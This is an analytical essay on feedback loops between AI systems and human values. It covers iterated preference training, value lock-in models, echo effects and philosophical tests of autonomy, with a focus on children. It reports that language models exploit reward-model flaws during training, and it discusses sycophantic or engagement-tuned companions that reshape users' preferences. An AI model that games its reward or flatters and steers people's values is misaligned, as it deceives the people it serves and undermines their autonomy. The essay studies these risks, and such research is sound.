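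Hardt's conclusions differ so much from those of Wei and colleagues mainly because Hardt assumes that the model can't influence part of the data. That assumption is plausible for children, who have parents, friends and temperaments of their own, so an ε of 1 seems unlikely. But in the agreement example, something other than the model also shapes people at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.9, and they still end up 16 points apart.

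### Why values are harder to model

The agreement example reduces people to one number. But a real adviser has to be honest, kind, brief and much else, and more of one quality can mean less of another. A system might keep the right amount of agreement while people slowly stopped caring whether it was honest, and an evaluation that scored only agreement would miss the change.

The example also assumes that people respond in proportion to the system, but real responses could be uneven. People might get used to a little extra praise but find constant praise repellent, and the drift would then stop by itself. Or they might keep their standards up to some point and then abandon them. If people stayed at 40 while the system was below 60 and jumped to 80 once it passed 60, the loop with an overshoot of 2 would have stable points at both 42 and 82. A company that launched an unusually flattering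 companion could then end up 40 points above a cautious rival.

Influence also varies from person to person. If half the people follow the system completely and the other half ignore it, the average is the same as if everyone had an ε of 0.5, and the system settles at 44 in both cases. But in the divided population, half the people have moved by 4 points and the rest haven't moved. Developers who look only at the average could not tell these populations apart.

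The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, as if people had no memory. This assumption suits children especially badly. If a company replaced its 2035 AI companion with the 2026 version, people who had grown up in between would not go back to the tastes of 2026. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which earlier models continue to affect the data. Retraining can still converge in these extensions, under a broader version of the sensitivity condition.

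### Repeated preference-based training

Preference-based training is often a loop, even if people's preferences never change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how four rounds of comparisons and training affect overoptimisation, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. A large, fixed reward model stood in for human raters. In each round, it compared answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the results.

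The small reward model grew more accurate with each round, though the gains leveled off after about three rounds. The most reliable approach was to keep the comparisons from every round and restart the language model from the same early version each time. When training continued from the latest language model instead, the model often did not recover from flaws it had picked up earlier.

Wolf and colleagues note that their loop is a case of performative prediction, since each reward model changes the answers that raters compare next. They say the sensitivity condition generally fails because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the language model's behaviour. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses methods that train a language model directly on preferences and concludes that repeated training on a model's own outputs can make it unstable or collapse the variety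 of its outputs.

The simulated raters never changed, so the experiment shows how the loop behaves when AI has no influence on people. But the recommended practice of keeping old comparisons would also help if people did change. In the agreement example at ε = 0.9, seven retrainings on only the latest ratings take the system to 51.4. If the company kept equal numbers of ratings from every round, the system would reach only 44.9, because the early ratings would hold it back. It would still move toward 60 as the early ratings became a smaller share of the total, but far more slowly.

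### When people also change for other reasons

People's tastes change because of schools, fashions and economic crises as well as AI. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both kinds of change in one formula:

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t$$

At time $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from a source $P_t$ that the model doesn't influence, and the rest responds to the model as before. The condition for retraining to work then loosens to $\varepsilon<\gamma/\big((1-\alpha_{\min})\beta\big)$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest outside share at any time. If a fifth of the data always comes from outside, the limit in the agreement example rises from 1 to 1.25.

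Including ratings from people AI doesn't reach also reduces the drift. Suppose a fifth of the ratings always come from such people, whose average stays at 40. With ε = 0.9 for everyone else and an overshoot of 2, the system settles at 47.1 instead of 60.

The outside group's average may change over time. If it rose by one point per round, the stable point would rise by about 0.7 points per round, and the retrained system would trail it by roughly two and a half points. Lee and Zrnic prove that the loss from trailing grows with the total distance the stable point moves, so retraining can follow slow changes but not rapid swings.

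Outside change also makes influence harder to detect. If raters' average rose from 40 to 42, AI might be the cause, or schools might have started to teach gentler criticism. The ratings would look the same in either case, so estimating ε from them would require some way to separate the two causes.

### How long would it take?

A company can retrain its model every month, but children take years to grow up, so the number of retrainings is a poor measure of how fast AI's influence spreads among raters. Suppose that raters are spread evenly over the ages 18 to 67, and that everyone who turns 18 from 2035 onwards, as Mira does, grew up with AI. Each year, one of the 50 age groups leaves and a new one enters. People raised with AI would make up a tenth of raters by 2040, a fifth by 2045, half by 2060 and all of them by 2085. If these people chose agreement 80 times in 100, as Mira does, and everyone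 else 60 times, raters as a whole would choose it 64 times in 100 in 2045. The reward model's gap would then be 0.58, compared with 0.41 if no raters had grown up with AI.

The agreement example can use the same timetable. Suppose the company retrains its system every year, and each new age group's taste depends, with ε = 0.9, on the system's average level of agreement between its members' ninth and eighteenth birthdays. Everyone older keeps a taste of 40, and the overshoot is 2.

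| Year | Raters raised with AI | Raters' average | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0% | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| 2045 | 20% | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| 2060 | 50% | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| 2085 | 100% | 42.6 | 44.6 |
| Eventually | 100% | 58.0 | 60.0 |

Even with this very strong influence, the system moves less than 3 points in 50 years. Once the whole workforce has grown up with AI, the average rater is about 42 and formed the preference at about 13, so a full turn of the loop takes nearly 30 years. The seven turns needed to get halfway to 60 would take about two centuries. Hardt's reassuring theorem guarantees that, with influence at 90%, the error, measured by the angle between the model and the stable signal, shrinks to about a tenth of its initial size in 22 rounds. A platform that retrains daily on people's clicks would complete those rounds in about three weeks, but a loop that depends on preferences formed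 in childhood would take centuries.

The loop would run faster if companies relied on younger raters. If all raters were aged 18 to 27, everyone rating in 2045 would have grown up with AI, and each cycle would take about ten years. Influence on adults would speed up the loop further, since an adult can get used to one model and rate its successor within months.

The overshoot matters as much as the timetable. Every movement in the table is proportional to the overshoot, so an overshoot of 10 instead of 2 would put the system at about 63 by 2085. A company that halved its overshoot would halve the drift, even if it couldn't reduce how strongly its product influenced children.

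## Could a whole society's values become stuck?

In the retraining example, the right amount of agreement was always 40. But the values that suit a society can change with its circumstances. As a population ages, for example, people may need to care more about looking after old relatives. AI could therefore do harm by keeping people's values fixed as well as by changing them. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes dominant and hard to revise.

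Researchers have modelled two ways AI might cause a whole society's values to become stuck. Personal assistants might keep pulling people back to what they used to value, or people and AI might echo each other's opinions until new evidence no longer changes anyone's mind.

### Assistants that remember old values

Tomašev and colleagues give each simulated person an assistant that stores a picture of the person's values. Those values move for four reasons: random exploration, the influence of friends, learning from circumstances, and the pull of the assistant, which acts on its stored picture. The pull has strength α, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. Circumstances call for a value E, which drifts at a steady speed v, and people learn from circumstances at rate w. Without exploration and friends, the person's values V and the assistant's picture M change at these rates per step:

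$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V)\qquad\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

Eventually V, M and E all move at speed v. The picture moves that fast only if it trails the person by v/λ, so the assistant drags the person back by αv/λ at every step. Learning has to make up for the drag and still move the person forward by v, which means that w(E − V) = v + αv/λ. People therefore trail their circumstances by

$$E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

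This matches the paper's own result. The table uses v = 0.01 and w = 0.1.

| Assistant's pull α | Update rate λ | How far people trail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | – | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

An assistant that updates quickly barely delays changes in people's values. But with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, people live by values that suited their circumstances 50 steps ago, compared with 10 steps without AI. A step has no fixed length in the model, so 50 steps could be about four years if a step is a month, or 50 years if it is a year.

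People might not notice the delay. In the model, they are more likely to use an assistant that matches them well. The chance that they use it is $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where d is the gap between their values and the assistant's picture of those values. In the example, the gap is v/λ = 0.2. With the paper's default γ of 5, people use the assistant 82% of the time, although their values are 0.5 out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Sycophancy makes it worse because the assistant seems closer to the user than it is.

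### Stuck or slow?

The main simulations follow 1,000 people and their assistants, with values on 60 separate scales. The stronger the assistants' pull, the worse people's values fit their circumstances and the longer they take to recover from a sudden change. In one run, circumstances jumped by 1.5 units. People whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 soon adapted, but those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 were still badly adapted, and still using their assistants, when the run ended 120 steps later.

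The researchers describe this second group as trapped, but judging by their equations, it was probably mostly slow. With the paper's default rates, about 37% of the jump would remain after 120 steps at a pull of 0.5, compared with 6% at 0.1. The 37% would then halve roughly every 90 steps. The researchers also prove that such disturbances always die away if the assistant updates at all. If it never updates (λ = 0), people do get stuck. With α = 0.2 and w = 0.1, they would move only a third of the way towards any new circumstances and stay there.

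A constitution written by a developer can have a similar effect if it is never updated. Suppose values of +1 and −1 would suit the circumstances of two communities, and the constitution is set at 0. If assistants move towards their users and towards the constitution at the same rate of 0.05, the communities settle permanently at +0.5 and −0.5.

People also shape their own circumstances, through institutions such as schools and courts. Suppose these move towards people's average values at a rate of 0.1. In the example, circumstances would then change by 0.005 a step without AI and by 0.0017 with it. People would trail their circumstances by only 0.08, because circumstances would be changing more slowly too. A researcher who measured only this gap would miss most of the effect, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation.

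### The case for adaptive alignment

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should weaken its pull when a person's values fit their circumstances badly, and restore it once they fit again. In their simulation, this freed people whom a constant pull of 0.8 would have held back. The assistant also had to update its picture of people's values faster, because an outdated picture pulled them back later.

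The proposal requires someone to measure which values the circumstances call for. The researchers concede that a real system would have to rely on proxies, and that their model treats every change in circumstances as one that people should follow. If a country slid towards persecuting a minority, an adaptive assistant would give less weight to a user's older, more tolerant values when they mattered most.

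The model is also pessimistic because it assumes that an assistant only ever reminds people of their past. Tomašev and colleagues prove that any constant pull makes people's values fit worse, but the result depends on that assumption. A real assistant could help people understand how the world has changed. To cancel the delay in the example, it would have to make them learn five times as fast, raising w from 0.1 to 0.5. But if half of what people learned about the world came filtered through the assistant's outdated picture, they would trail by 1.2 instead of 0.5.

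### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also get stuck because they mistake an AI's repetition of their own views for independent confirmation. Suppose Mira tells a chatbot that good friends always take your side. The chatbot's developer trains the next version on what users like her say, and the new version tells her the same thing. She takes this as a second opinion, although the chatbot learned it partly from her.

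*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. At each step, everyone takes a noisy measurement. The AI then combines people's beliefs with its own, and people combine the AI's belief with theirs. Each side discounts what it hears, with the AI giving each person's confidence a weight of λ₁ and each person giving the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. These trust weights are unrelated to the update rate λ above. Neither the AI nor the people correct for the fact that the beliefs they hear partly reflect their own earlier ones.

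With 101 agents and trust of 0.1 in both directions, suppose each person holds one unit of confidence. The AI counts a tenth of each person's unit, which adds up to 10 units across 100 people. Each person then counts a tenth of the AI's 10 units and gets back exactly the one unit they started with. In general, the amount that comes back is

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is above 1, each round trip increases people's confidence. At trust of 0.2, each round trip multiplies it by 4, so ten multiply it by about a million. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so it soon stops mattering. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on exactly the right answer. People's own measurements would still average out to the truth, but would no longer affect their overall beliefs.

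The group's final belief can be close to the truth without being exactly right. The group locks in the errors of its early measurements, but when 100 people make independent errors, most of them cancel. At a trust level of 0.105, just above the threshold, the final belief would typically be wrong by about 2% of the error in a single measurement. The danger is much greater if people start with the same mistake, because shared errors do not cancel.

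The low threshold also depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI treated all its users together as one source as reliable as itself, then (N − 1)λ₁ would be 1 no matter how many users it had. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

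### A simulation and a million chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read the group's opinions and advised each person. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

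The instructions probably contributed to this, because they told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and that they "must take a unambiguous stance". Nobody received new evidence, so the simulation could not test whether evidence would have changed their minds.

Language models may also converge because of their own characteristics. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of language models usually reached consensus, but that their final opinions depended much more on the topic and the models' built-in biases than on their starting opinions. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), agents that could talk only to their neighbours in a ring kept more of their disagreement when they ran on Claude than on DeepSeek.

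For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity was how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

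Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have discovered more things to do with the models. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall among the heaviest, though people who got little out of the chatbot may have stopped using it.

The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. In a separate analysis of the heaviest 1% of users, the results for all six measures of diversity pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant.

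Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. A new version may immediately attract different requests because it is better at some tasks, without changing anyone's beliefs. The measure also counts subjects and ignores opinions, so two users arguing opposite sides of the abortion debate would look alike. The logs therefore give some evidence that AI narrows what people talk about, but very little that it narrows what they value. In 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno still described the full loop, in which AI makes people more alike and then learns from them, as unstudied.

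### Lag or false consensus?

The two models predict different responses to changing circumstances. If assistants only slow people down, heavy users will adapt late, but they will eventually adapt. If people and AI echo each other above the threshold, they will not adapt at all. Nobody has tested this on real people yet.

The two models also imply opposite remedies. In the Tomašev model, faster learning from users shortens the delay by keeping the assistant's picture of them current. In the Qiu model, learning more strongly from users raises λ₁ and can push the group over the threshold. A developer can avoid this conflict by training AI to track where opinions come from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to recognise reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a simulated loop with people who passed on the AI's own reports, this training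 reduced drift and related errors by 65% to 91%.

"False" has a clear meaning in the Qiu model because there is one true number to find, but values may have no such number. A person who believes in moral truth can keep the model as it is and treat moral experience as the measurements. Anyone else could replace the true number with whatever people would conclude from their own lives. A consensus would then be false if it had drifted away from what people's own experience supports. Mira, for instance, can learn from experience whether advisers who always agree with her help her make good decisions.

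The double counting is a mistake even if there is no true answer. If 100 people think that 100 independent minds agree with them, when they are mostly hearing their own views repeated, they are more certain than they should be. A consensus can also be harmful even if its average is right, since different lives may call for different values. If two communities need values of +1 and −1 but both settle at 0, the average is correct but each community is off by 1.

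### Would rival systems or human contact help?

Competition helps only if it breaks the loop into smaller ones. Suppose 100 people and their AI systems trust one another at 0.15. The general form of the Qiu model gives these results:

| Arrangement | Confidence returned per unit |
|---|---|
| One system for everyone | 2.25 |
| Four systems, and people trust each as much as they would the one | 9 |
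| Four systems, and people divide the same trust among them | 2.25 |
| Four systems, each used by a different 25 people | 0.56 |

Only the last arrangement is below the threshold of 1. If four chatbots all learned from the same people, their agreement adds little, though someone who consults all four may feel well informed. Systems can also learn from one another. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two people who never met but whose assistants trained on each other's output. When the assistants learned faster from each other than from their users, they grew alike and stopped matching either user.

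Competing AI systems may already have similar leanings. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to improve social media posts without changing their meaning. The models shifted the opinions in the posts, in largely similar directions across families. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), 12 models from four providers proposed similar scientific hypotheses, so consulting several added little variety.

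The similarity between models is easy to overstate, though. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that different models give nearly the same answers to open questions. The original test was so lenient that it counted 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas as alike. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt made answers more varied.

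When AI systems do differ, the benefit can be large. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) reports a simulation of 60 people judging whether a claim was true. Giving each person an independent AI prediction, instead of one that everyone shared, raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99%.

Human contact helps less than one might expect. In the Tomašev model, friends pull each other equally in opposite directions, which leaves the average delay unchanged. If half the people in the example had no AI and the two halves never met, the half without AI would trail by 0.1 and the half with it by 0.5. Close contact would bring both towards 0.3, so AI users would catch up a little and everyone else would fall further behind. In the Qiu model, extra links between people can only strengthen the echo. For example, Mira counts the chatbot's opinion twice if she also hears it from a friend who got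 it from the same chatbot.

When people communicate through AI, they can spread its bias further. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a Twitter network in which 60% of users let AI edit their posts. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the bias AI added in one round of editing, because users absorbed each other's edited opinions and then posted again.

But both models leave out much of what friends do, such as describing experiences that a chatbot never had or asking where someone got an idea. Experiments with real people are more encouraging. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study in which AI-only groups lost variety as they revised one another's stories, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and variety.

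### Children who start without settled values

A child's starting point makes only a temporary difference in the Tomašev model. Suppose the preference that suits a child's circumstances is 0 and she starts there, but her new assistant starts with an estimate based on the average user, 1. With α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and w = 0.1, she moves about halfway to 1 within ten steps. The effect then halves about every 46 steps.

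In the Qiu model, a late start can matter much more. Suppose a group above the threshold has echoed its opinion until the AI is as confident as if it had made 10,000 measurements. A child arrives with one measurement of her own. She trusts the AI at 0.1, so she counts its opinion as 1,000 measurements, and her own experience makes up about 0.1% of what she believes. New generations often change a society's values because they see things afresh, but a generation of such children would adopt the old consensus almost at once. Below the threshold, the AI's confidence would reflect mostly real experience, and a child who relied on it would be learning from other people much as children always have.

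Neither model represents childhood. Both follow a fixed group in which nobody is born, grows up or dies, and Tomašev and colleagues say that theirs is reasonable only within a single generation. A model of childhood would need people to enter with values from their parents and friends, and to leave when they die. It would also need rates of learning and trust that change with age. If people stopped revising their values at 25, for example, any delay they had built up by then would become permanent, and society would change only as younger people replaced older ones.

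Such a model would also have to link generations by training each AI system on the judgements of adults who grew up with earlier systems. It would need measurements of how strongly an assistant influences a child, which the persuasion experiments with adults can't provide.

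## How does AI influence differ from upbringing by parents and schools?

Even an exact measurement of how strongly AI influences children would not show that the influence is bad. Parents and schools deliberately shape the values of children who will grow up to judge parenting and schools, and few people call that a vicious circle. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, points out that people have always faced an alignment problem with their own children. Caregivers pass on their values but also give children room to experiment and reject what they have learned, which lets each generation adapt to a changed world.

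This objection is right that a preference can be sound even if someone taught it. A woman who learned honesty from her mother still has good reasons to be honest. But the circularity argument is only that approval is weak evidence when the thing approved of helped produce that approval. People already reason this way about upbringing. The Chinese students who used the new politics textbooks trusted officials more, but hardly anyone would cite their trust as proof that the officials were honest.

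Some philosophers also think ordinary upbringing needs more justification than it gets. *Special Agents* argues that if children are persons, parents' authority over them needs a defence, because the same power over adults would be oppressive. In *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, Clayton (2013) holds that parents should not enrol a young child in any controversial way of life, including resolute atheism. If these philosophers are right, an AI companion that behaves no worse than a typical parent could still be doing something wrong.

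### Five possible differences

| | Parents | State curriculum | Television | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches very many children | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a few products dominate |
| Adapts to each child | Yes | Only through teachers | No | Yes |
| Works in private | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Aims at profit | No | Rarely | Often | Usually |
| Answers to outsiders | Under family law | To voters and courts | To regulators | Under rules that are still new |

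These features all existed before AI, but one product can now reach as many children as television does and also give each child the private, responsive attention that used to come only from people.

Reach matters because the influences of separate families partly cancel out. Suppose each family moves its child's taste for agreement by 10 points on a 100-point scale, up or down at random. Across 10,000 families, the average would typically move by only 0.1 points. A single product that moved every child up by 10 points would move the average by 10. But real families share religions, languages and fashions, so their influences are not independent. If the correlation were just 0.1, the average would typically move by about 3 points. Shared culture therefore already moves the average somewhat, as a shared product would, and a national curriculum moves it more.

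Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed, though the effect on each person was tiny. In another study they cite, people who left Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less and became less polarised. Both studies are about social media, and neither is about children, but they suggest that one company's choices can affect a whole population.

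Parents adapt to their children all day, usually with some idea of what would be good for the child beyond what makes her smile. Television producers try to raise audience figures, from which they can learn how many children watched but not what would keep a particular child watching. Video recommendations already adapt to the individual, and an AI companion can do so sentence by sentence. The danger depends on what the company measures. An AI tutor tuned for how well pupils solve new problems a month later would adapt very differently from one tuned for minutes of use.

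An AI companion's influence is harder to notice because its conversations with a child are private. Two classmates who watched the same programme can argue about it the next day, and a parent can read a textbook. Mira's friends have never seen her conversations with her companion, and their own conversations with AI are different. However, the company may have a record of every word. Researchers with access to it could study a companion far more thoroughly than a family, because nobody records what parents say at dinner.

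Profit is the least distinctive of the five features. Advertisers have paid for children's television for decades, and a school or charity can run an AI tutor without trying to make money. Parents also have interests of their own. *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl, 2025) discusses philosopher Colin Macleod's view that part of the value of being a parent is the prospect of passing on one's own way of life. But parents have to live with the results. If Mira reached 18 unable to keep a friend, the company might have gained a loyal customer, but her parents would suffer with her.

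The law holds parents accountable, at least on paper. The legal scholar Gregg Strauss describes parenthood as a political office that the law must create and limit so that children get what the community owes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, most countries have ratified the 1989 United Nations convention that gives children a right to have their best interests treated as a primary consideration. In practice, parents have wide freedom to shape their children's values. Hohl knows of no country that denies them the right to do so deliberately, and notes that the state often cannot check their motives. A child can also delete an AI companion, an advantage she lacks with her parents.

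### Could AI widen a child's world?

A child whose family and neighbours all share one religion could ask a chatbot what other people believe. She could also use it to take up chess, Arabic or geology when nobody nearby knows anything about them. Hohl argues that parents must ensure that their children meet significant influences the parents do not control. An AI tutor could be one of these, but not if parents could set it to repeat their own views. The German mentors had the largest effect on children who were missing something at home, so a good tutor might also matter most to such children.

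AI could give each child more choices and still make a society less varied. If 100 isolated villages each had their own idea of a good life, a chatbot that told every child about the same five other ideas would give her six to choose from instead of one. But if most children picked the idea the chatbot described most attractively, the villages would end up with far fewer ways of life between them. Kanwal and Tran cite a similar result for creative work, in which generative AI improved individuals' work but made the group's work less varied.

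### When is a preference a person's own?

Comparing AI with parents and schools doesn't settle which kinds of influence are acceptable. Philosophers have proposed several tests, but most work better for adults than for children.

The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit what is available. Such preferences make satisfaction a poor measure of how well a society treats people, because a fox that has stopped wanting grapes seems to lose nothing by going without them. Elster distinguished these preferences from deliberate character planning, as when an injured runner decides to learn to love swimming.

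Elster's idea of adaptive preferences explains how a lack of options can distort what people want, as when a lonely child concludes that she never wanted friends. Mira's taste for agreement is different, because nobody took honest advisers away from her. An AI companion can also change what a child wants while leaving all her options in place.

Another common test is whether a person endorses her desires when she reflects on them. But manipulation may have affected her reflection as much as her desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains. Asking whether she endorses her endorsement raises the same problem, because manipulation may have affected that judgment too.

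History-based accounts of autonomy are meant to escape this regress by making autonomy depend on how a person came to have her desires. The philosopher Alfred Mele compares two equally hard-working academics. Ann developed her devotion to work by herself. Beth was given hers by brainwashers, whom her dean hired to make her more like Ann. Both women now want the same things and approve of wanting them, so only their histories can explain why Ann seems autonomous and Beth does not.

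John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. Her acceptance must also come from adequate reflection. Christman (2020) stresses in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* that endorsement does not count under conditions that effectively prevent all reflection.

### Why childhood is the hard case

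Beth already had settled values when the brainwashers arrived, and they bypassed her ability to think about new ones. A six-year-old has few settled values and has developed little of that ability. Nobody can get consent from the child's mature self, because it does not exist yet. Asking the child after she grows up doesn't solve the problem either, because her approval may be a product of the same influence.

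The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought adults should hold some of a child's future rights in trust until she can use them, as Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. A baby can't yet walk down the street, but cutting off her legs would violate her future right to do so. Similarly, parents should not close off important choices before she is old enough to make them.

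Millum distinguishes three versions of this right. A weak version protects only the child's developing capacities, which few people dispute. A strong version requires parents to keep as many options open as possible, which would make some ordinary decisions wrong. For example, a mother who moves to another city for a better job might violate it if the new school taught one fewer language. A moderate version protects a reasonable range of options and is more plausible, but Millum argues that it needs a further principle to determine which options matter.

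The right to an open future also places few limits on influencing what a child comes to want. Adults have no right to be free from all influence on their preferences, so Millum concludes that influencing a child's preferences cannot violate such a right in advance. The method of influence can still be wrong. It is wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent so that he stops wanting whisky, but not to tell him about the link between alcohol and cancer. Mira's companion could leave every career, religion and friendship open to her and still change which of them she wants, so a defender of children would have to object to its method.

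Clayton asks instead how the grown child would judge her upbringing. When people think freely, they disagree about religion and the good life, so parents who enrol a child in a religion know that she may later object to it. Clayton considers that a strong reason not to enrol her. But the argument relies on people continuing to disagree. If an AI companion were so persuasive that almost nobody later objected to its lessons, the risk of objection would be small even though its influence was enormous. Clayton could reply that such people had not formed their views freely. The objection to the companion would then be based on their lack of freedom, and their approval would not settle whether its influence was acceptable.

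Hohl gives parents more room than Clayton does. Hohl lets them try to convince a child of their own views if they encourage reflection, argue truthfully, respect other views, avoid threats and don't use the child for their own ends. They must also allow outside influences and not try to control which values she finally adopts. An important advantage of these conditions for judging AI is that an observer could check many of them while the child is still young, without relying on what she later says.

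In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political theorist Amy Gutmann accepts that education is a loop, in which citizens shape the schools that shape future citizens, and tries to keep that loop open to revision. Gutmann would have parents, citizens and professional educators share authority over education, but none of them could use it to suppress rational discussion of different ways of life or to exclude any child who can be educated. An AI company that reached most children would have comparable power but no place in this arrangement. Individual parents could refuse the product, but citizens as a group would have little say in what it taught.

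### The value change problem

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann described the "value change problem", which is that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values but should not prevent legitimate ones either. She judges legitimacy by how a change comes about rather than by the resulting values, since the old and new values may lead to opposite judgments of the result. Her main criteria are how much the person determines the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

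Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make members love it. A recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and Finley becomes obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's is unclear, because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing and made it harder to stop.

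AI could block legitimate changes in a person's values by recommending only what suits their existing values, or by pursuing a crude measure of those values too effectively. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that explicit measures narrow people's attention. For example, a school that concentrates on grades may stop noticing curiosity, and then can't learn that its grades leave something out. A reading tutor that awarded points for every finished book could likewise teach a child to prefer short books. Ammann does not propose abolishing measures, since a teacher can't compare thousands of pupils without them.

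Ammann offers these criteria as a starting point and leaves parenting and education for later work. If they were applied literally to children, compulsory reading lessons would fail because a seven-year-old can't stop them, even though learning to read gives her much more control over her later values. A better test for children might be whether an influence leaves them more able to question and revise their values as they grow up, including the values it taught them.

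### Kanwal and Tran's conditions

Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions on how an AI system may affect people's preferences while it tries to improve their lives:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among a person's wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a limit, added up over time |
| Reflective endorsement | Judged by her final preferences, the person has little regret about how things went |
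| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a chosen baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences do not grow, on average |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options |

Bounded influence is the most precise of these. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ the system's policy, $\pi_0$ the baseline and $d$ a measure of distance. The gap at time $t$ is the distance between her expected preferences in the two cases:

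$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

No gap may exceed $\delta_{\max}$, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a budget $B$. Suppose a companion raises a child's taste for agreement by one extra point a month. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which add up to 45 after nine months and 55 after ten. If $B$ is 50, the companion exceeds the budget in the tenth month.

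Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ in this formula to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a sudden jump to just under the maximum would pass. The budget is also a poor fit for education because it penalises lasting changes, which education aims to produce. A one-point increase in curiosity, measured monthly for nine years, would use 108 points, while a 10-point craze that lasted four months would use only 40.

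The result also depends heavily on the baseline, for which Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as scoring Bob by his final preferences, since a system can pass by changing the person who will judge it. Epistemic integrity is harder to pass this way because its standard doesn't depend on her preferences. In earlier research by Kanwal and Tran, students' preferences about education rested partly on mistaken beliefs, and correcting those beliefs changed the preferences. But this condition covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran don't claim their five conditions are the only reasonable ones, and they think requirements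 should be stricter for systems with more influence.

### Three test cases

An AI tutor might make a child curious, an AI companion might make ordinary friction between people seem intolerable, and another AI tutor might teach a contested moral view well.

| Test | Curiosity tutor | Frictionless companion | Moral tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammann's self-determination | Probably passes | Probably fails | Passes if the child can argue back |
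| Inner coherence | Probably passes | Can pass if she stops wanting friends | Depends on her other values |
| Reflective endorsement | Probably passes | Can pass | Probably passes |
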